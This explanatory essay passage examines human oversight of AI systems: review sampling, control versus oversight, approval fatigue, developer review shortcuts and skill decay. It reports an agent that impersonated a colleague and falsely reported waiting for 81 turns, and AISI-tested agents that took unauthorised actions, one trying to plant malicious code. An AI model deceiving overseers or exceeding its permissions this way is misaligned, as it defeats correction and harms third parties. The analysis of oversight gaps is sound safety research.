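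Some AI companies send far less to people for review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, of which people review about 50, or 1 in 2,000.

Referral also requires human work before it begins. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats referral as a statistical problem in which an organisation wants to automate as much as possible while meeting its own experts' standards. The experts must first evaluate enough of the system's answers to show which ones it can safely release, and the paper derives a minimum for this work.

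### Checking cases and checking patterns

An agency can look for confident mistakes by examining a random sample of the files that the computer didn't refer. In the example, 20 of those 800 scores were wrong. If an officer thoroughly investigates 100 of the files, she has about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one error. She would probably correct only two or three of the 20, but finding even one would show the agency that its confident scores are not always right.

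A reviewing officer cannot detect some errors by reading a single file, however thoroughly. Suppose 12 percent of victims across a police force report a threat to kill, but only 4 percent do at one station, where officers ask the question while the accused man can hear. No single "no" from that station would look suspicious, because 88 percent of victims across the force give the same answer.

An auditor who takes 200 files from the station finds 8 "yes" answers instead of the expected 24. If the station's victims were like those elsewhere, the chance of finding 8 or fewer would be less than 1 in 10,000. This is strong evidence that something is different at the station, even though the auditor has found no answer that is clearly wrong.

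The audit gives a reason to check the 192 "no" answers, which a reviewer who spent an hour on each file would not have had. It doesn't show which answers are false, or even that any are, since the district may really have fewer threats. Finding out requires visiting the station and interviewing some of the victims again in private.

### Oversight and control

Checking a decision before it takes effect and auditing many decisions afterwards require different tools. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that laws and guidelines confuse the two. They use "control" to mean acting before or while a system runs to prevent a failure, and "oversight", in a narrower sense than usual, to mean mostly detecting failures, correcting them, and giving people reasons to avoid them.

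Preventing the police computer from calculating a score until an officer has interviewed the victim alone is a form of control, while the auditor's comparison of stations is oversight. Control needs either limits that someone can define in advance or a person who can judge each case in time. Oversight needs good records and people who understand the system well enough to recognise a failure from those records. An audit of the computer's logs would be useless at the station in the example if the logs didn't record who was in the room.

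The boundary between control and oversight isn't always clear. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector who rejects faulty products at the end of an automated production line. A manager could call this control, if the inspector is seen as part of the system, or oversight, if the inspector is seen as an outside check on it. They want organisations to state what each check is for and how it achieves this. An officer who presses "confirm" 300 times a day may be responsible for stopping each wrong score and for noticing that the form has stopped working, without enough time to check each score or enough data to tell whether the form still works.

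Oversight also needs control to prevent harm. The auditor's discovery protects future victims only if someone can make the station change its interviews. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, explored giving people control before a model goes into use, instead of only letting them react to its outputs. A police force could decide in advance that an officer must call every victim who has recently separated from the suspect, whatever confidence level the computer reports. This avoids the main weakness of referral because the rule doesn't depend on the computer reporting low confidence. It would catch some high-confidence mistakes, but only in the kinds of case that someone had anticipated.

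## Can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can read?

A police officer who reviews a risk score has one result to check, but someone who oversees an AI agent has a long series of actions to check. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a fault in a company's website. Over the next hour, the agent reads files, runs commands, rewrites code, tests the result and puts the new version online. The programmer can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent work and step in if something goes wrong. Most of the evidence on how well people oversee agents in either way comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

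### From one score to a sequence of actions

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a coding agent as a loop in which a model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. This loop can run without a person, like the mechanical arm that loosens a nut on the sea floor.

The overseer can't rely on checking the finished product. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that programmers who review an agent's code may see no trace of the commands it ran or the passwords and other secrets it read. Code is also harder to judge than a risk score. An officer who doubts a "medium" rating has only "low" and "high" to consider, while a programmer may have to review 500 lines that could have been written correctly in many ways.

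The agent also writes much of what the overseer reads. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. An overseer who read only these reports would have seen no problem beyond a colleague who was slow to reply.

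Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the typical run, the error occurred 18 percent of the way through, and the failure became visible about two-thirds of a run later. In a run of 200 actions, the error would occur near action 36 and the visible failure more than 130 actions later. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it.

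A person who read the whole log might have caught many of these errors. But the study covered only failures, and an AI model found the contradictions after reading each run to the end. An overseer has to spot them while the agent is working, without knowing whether anything is wrong.

### A hundred minutes of review in every hour

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. The attention required per hour is:

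200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

One person who takes 30 seconds to review each action can't keep up with an agent that takes 200 actions an hour, even without breaks. The agent spends 18 seconds on each action, so if it has to wait for approval every time, each one takes 48 seconds and the agent completes only 75 an hour. If it keeps running unless the reviewer stops it, the reviewer gets through 120 actions an hour and leaves 80 unread. After an eight-hour day, the backlog is 640 actions, or more than five hours of reading.

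The reviewer could keep up by spending 18 seconds on each action, slightly less than the 20 seconds per target that an Israeli officer described. Adding a second reviewer would solve the problem for one agent, but many programmers run several agents at once.

Programmers already report such backlogs. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites interviews with developers. One developer's weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another said agents produced code faster than colleagues could review it. At 300 lines an hour, 15,000 lines would take 50 hours to read.

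### Reviewing only some of the actions

Overseers can save time by reviewing only the actions that could do serious harm. Many coding agents can act freely inside a "sandbox", a restricted part of the computer, but need permission for anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from the AI company OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went outside the sandbox and would have stopped to wait for a person under manual approval. At that rate, the agent with 200 actions an hour would need about 7 minutes of review per hour instead of 100.

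Reviewing only 720 of the 10,000 actions reduces the work but leaves the rest unchecked. If 20 of the 10,000 are harmful, 15 of those are among the 720, and a reviewer stops 80 percent of the harmful actions they examine, then 12 of the 20 are stopped.

| | Review all 10,000 | Review 720 at random | Review the 720 outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 30 seconds each | 83 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
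| Harmful actions examined | 20 | 1.4 | 15 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 16 | 1.2 | 12 |
| **Harmful actions that get through** | **4** | **18.8** | **8** |

In the same six hours, reviewing actions selected as risky stops about ten times as many harmful ones as reviewing a random sample. A random sample prevents very little harm, though it is still useful for finding patterns afterwards. Selection misses the five harmful actions inside the sandbox because nobody reviews them. Some harm also comes from a combination of actions. For example, an agent might copy customers' addresses into a report and later publish it. A reviewer who sees only the request to publish may have no reason to refuse it.

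A stricter selection would cover only actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and found that 0.8 percent of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, the agent in the example would take fewer than two such actions an hour, so a person could spend ten minutes on each. But Anthropic's own AI classified the actions, and it had limited knowledge of what happened outside the records. A reversible mistake also does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time to undo it.

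No published study seems to have measured how much human review an agent needs to reach a set level of reliability. If a person examines a share *c* of harmful actions and stops a share *h* of those, the share stopped overall is *c* × *h*. To stop 90 percent of all harmful actions, a reviewer who stops 95 percent of the ones they examine must examine about 95 percent of the total. A reviewer who stops only 80 percent of the ones they examine can't reach the target even by examining everything. An organisation therefore needs to measure what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch before it can work out how much they must review.

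### Approval fatigue

The 80 percent in the example is probably too high, because people who must approve many requests that are almost all harmless pay less attention to them over time. This decline is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission. Like the 95 percent of VioGén scores that Spanish police accept, this figure doesn't show whether anyone is paying attention, since most of the requests are probably safe. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, though a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.

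In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the request came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more others.

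These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with its own automated check. Even so, the result is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

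At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, someone who reviewed all 10,000 actions in the example would stop fewer than 3 of the 20 harmful ones. The reviewer who examined only 720 with full attention stopped 12. Cutting the number of requests could therefore improve safety if attention recovers. It may not recover completely, because 705 of the 720 requests would still be harmless.

Users also respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. In its earlier usage records, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

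Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to intervening when it matters. That is plausible, though an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), but 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that runs without stopping for approval. The records show that experienced users are still involved, but not how many harmful actions they miss.

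### What developers do instead

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025 about how they check agents. The developers did much of the work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it, and split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and did most of their checking at the end, when they reviewed the code.

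How closely the developers reviewed an agent's code depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several found an agent's code harder to understand than their own. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

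Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable description of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and a developer who read everything would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. But developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects stop checking its work where they are least able to notice an error. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts fail. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks.

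In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can't rely on tests to catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

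Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that asked its reviewers to flag work they felt unsure about would therefore have heard about few of these defects.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On the resolved tasks, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A manager who measured oversight by counting clicks would have mistaken this time for inactivity.

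A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the tests had failed, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second group is tiny, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Success rose from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. This suggests that feedback helps, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants who were advanced in the programming language resolved 57 percent of the hidden defects, while beginners resolved 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

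### Approving the plan

If people scrutinise plans more closely than individual requests, it may be better to involve them at the planning stage. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for 48 people to supervise agents operating live websites. The agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through a plan, but this didn't similarly improve people's ability to stop a problematic action once it was visible.

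The choice of strategy therefore had a more reliable effect on how many problems people faced than on how well they handled them. Chen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement is not enough, because people also have to recognise the moments that call for judgment. The agent in the simulated company had a reasonable task, and its plan to ask Alex Turner would have passed any review, so its overseer needed to notice when it changed the name on its account.

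People who are involved while an agent works can do more than catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that they can also add their own preferences and expertise, and adapt when the requirements change. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which examines oversight in scientific settings, also treats steering an agent as part of oversight, along with monitoring it and auditing its work afterwards.

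### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents and add a step about how companies train them:

1. Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the work.
2. People who hand work to agents practise these abilities less, and spend their time approving requests that are mostly routine.
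3. So the longer they use agents, the worse they become at overseeing them.
4. Companies use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate AI systems.
5. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce it, which makes oversight harder still.

The paper argues for a position and reviews other people's research, but it presents no new measurements. The research it cites documents parts of steps 2 and 3. In some of the studies, people who relied on automation lost skills, became less vigilant or accepted wrong answers. The paper also cites the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found, and early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, though that is not in itself a loss of ability.

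Mitchell and colleagues infer the rest. Most of their evidence concerns people who use AI, and they apply it to oversight because the user of an agent is usually also its overseer. But a company could have someone else review the agent's work, and that reviewer could stay in practice by doing the same work by hand for part of each week. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unassisted work for this reason. They describe the feedback loop in step 5 as "potential" and cite no case in which worn-out overseers were shown to have made an agent harder to oversee.

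A study by Balepur and colleagues, cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, comes closer to a direct test. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When people later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of the advantage it had given them. The study shows that people can fail to understand a particular piece of work, which is already a problem for a reviewer, but not that they lost the skill of programming.

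The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within one session, so rest might reverse it, as it did for Mackworth's observers. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents did about as well as the others at finding defects. This is some evidence that months of using agents doesn't seriously damage people's judgment, although 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

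Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users do, which suggests that people adapt to some extent, but not that they adapt enough.

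Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that it may be wrong. Better screens also can't shorten shifts or reduce quotas. They therefore want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. Employers could also check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse these records to monitor staff.

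The most radical objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences will produce such systems, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical. They add that companies increasingly train AI on feedback from other AI, which gives people less opportunity to correct it. But that trend would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because the approvals of tired people would have less influence on training.

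### A harmful change that a reviewer refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer reviewed the proposed change and rejected it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and the attempt to insert malicious code was the most serious case. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions had caused real harm.

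The refusal shows that human review can work against a capable agent. But it is a single success, like Petrov's, so it is weak evidence of how often review would work. AISI describes the margin in several of the cases as narrow, because the outcome depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

The maintainer was in a better position than most people who oversee agents. The project could not accept the change without the maintainer's approval. The maintainer also had only one proposal to judge, and had not spent the day approving the same agent's requests. AISI's own staff had no system for watching the agents in real time. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. They then contained it within about an hour.
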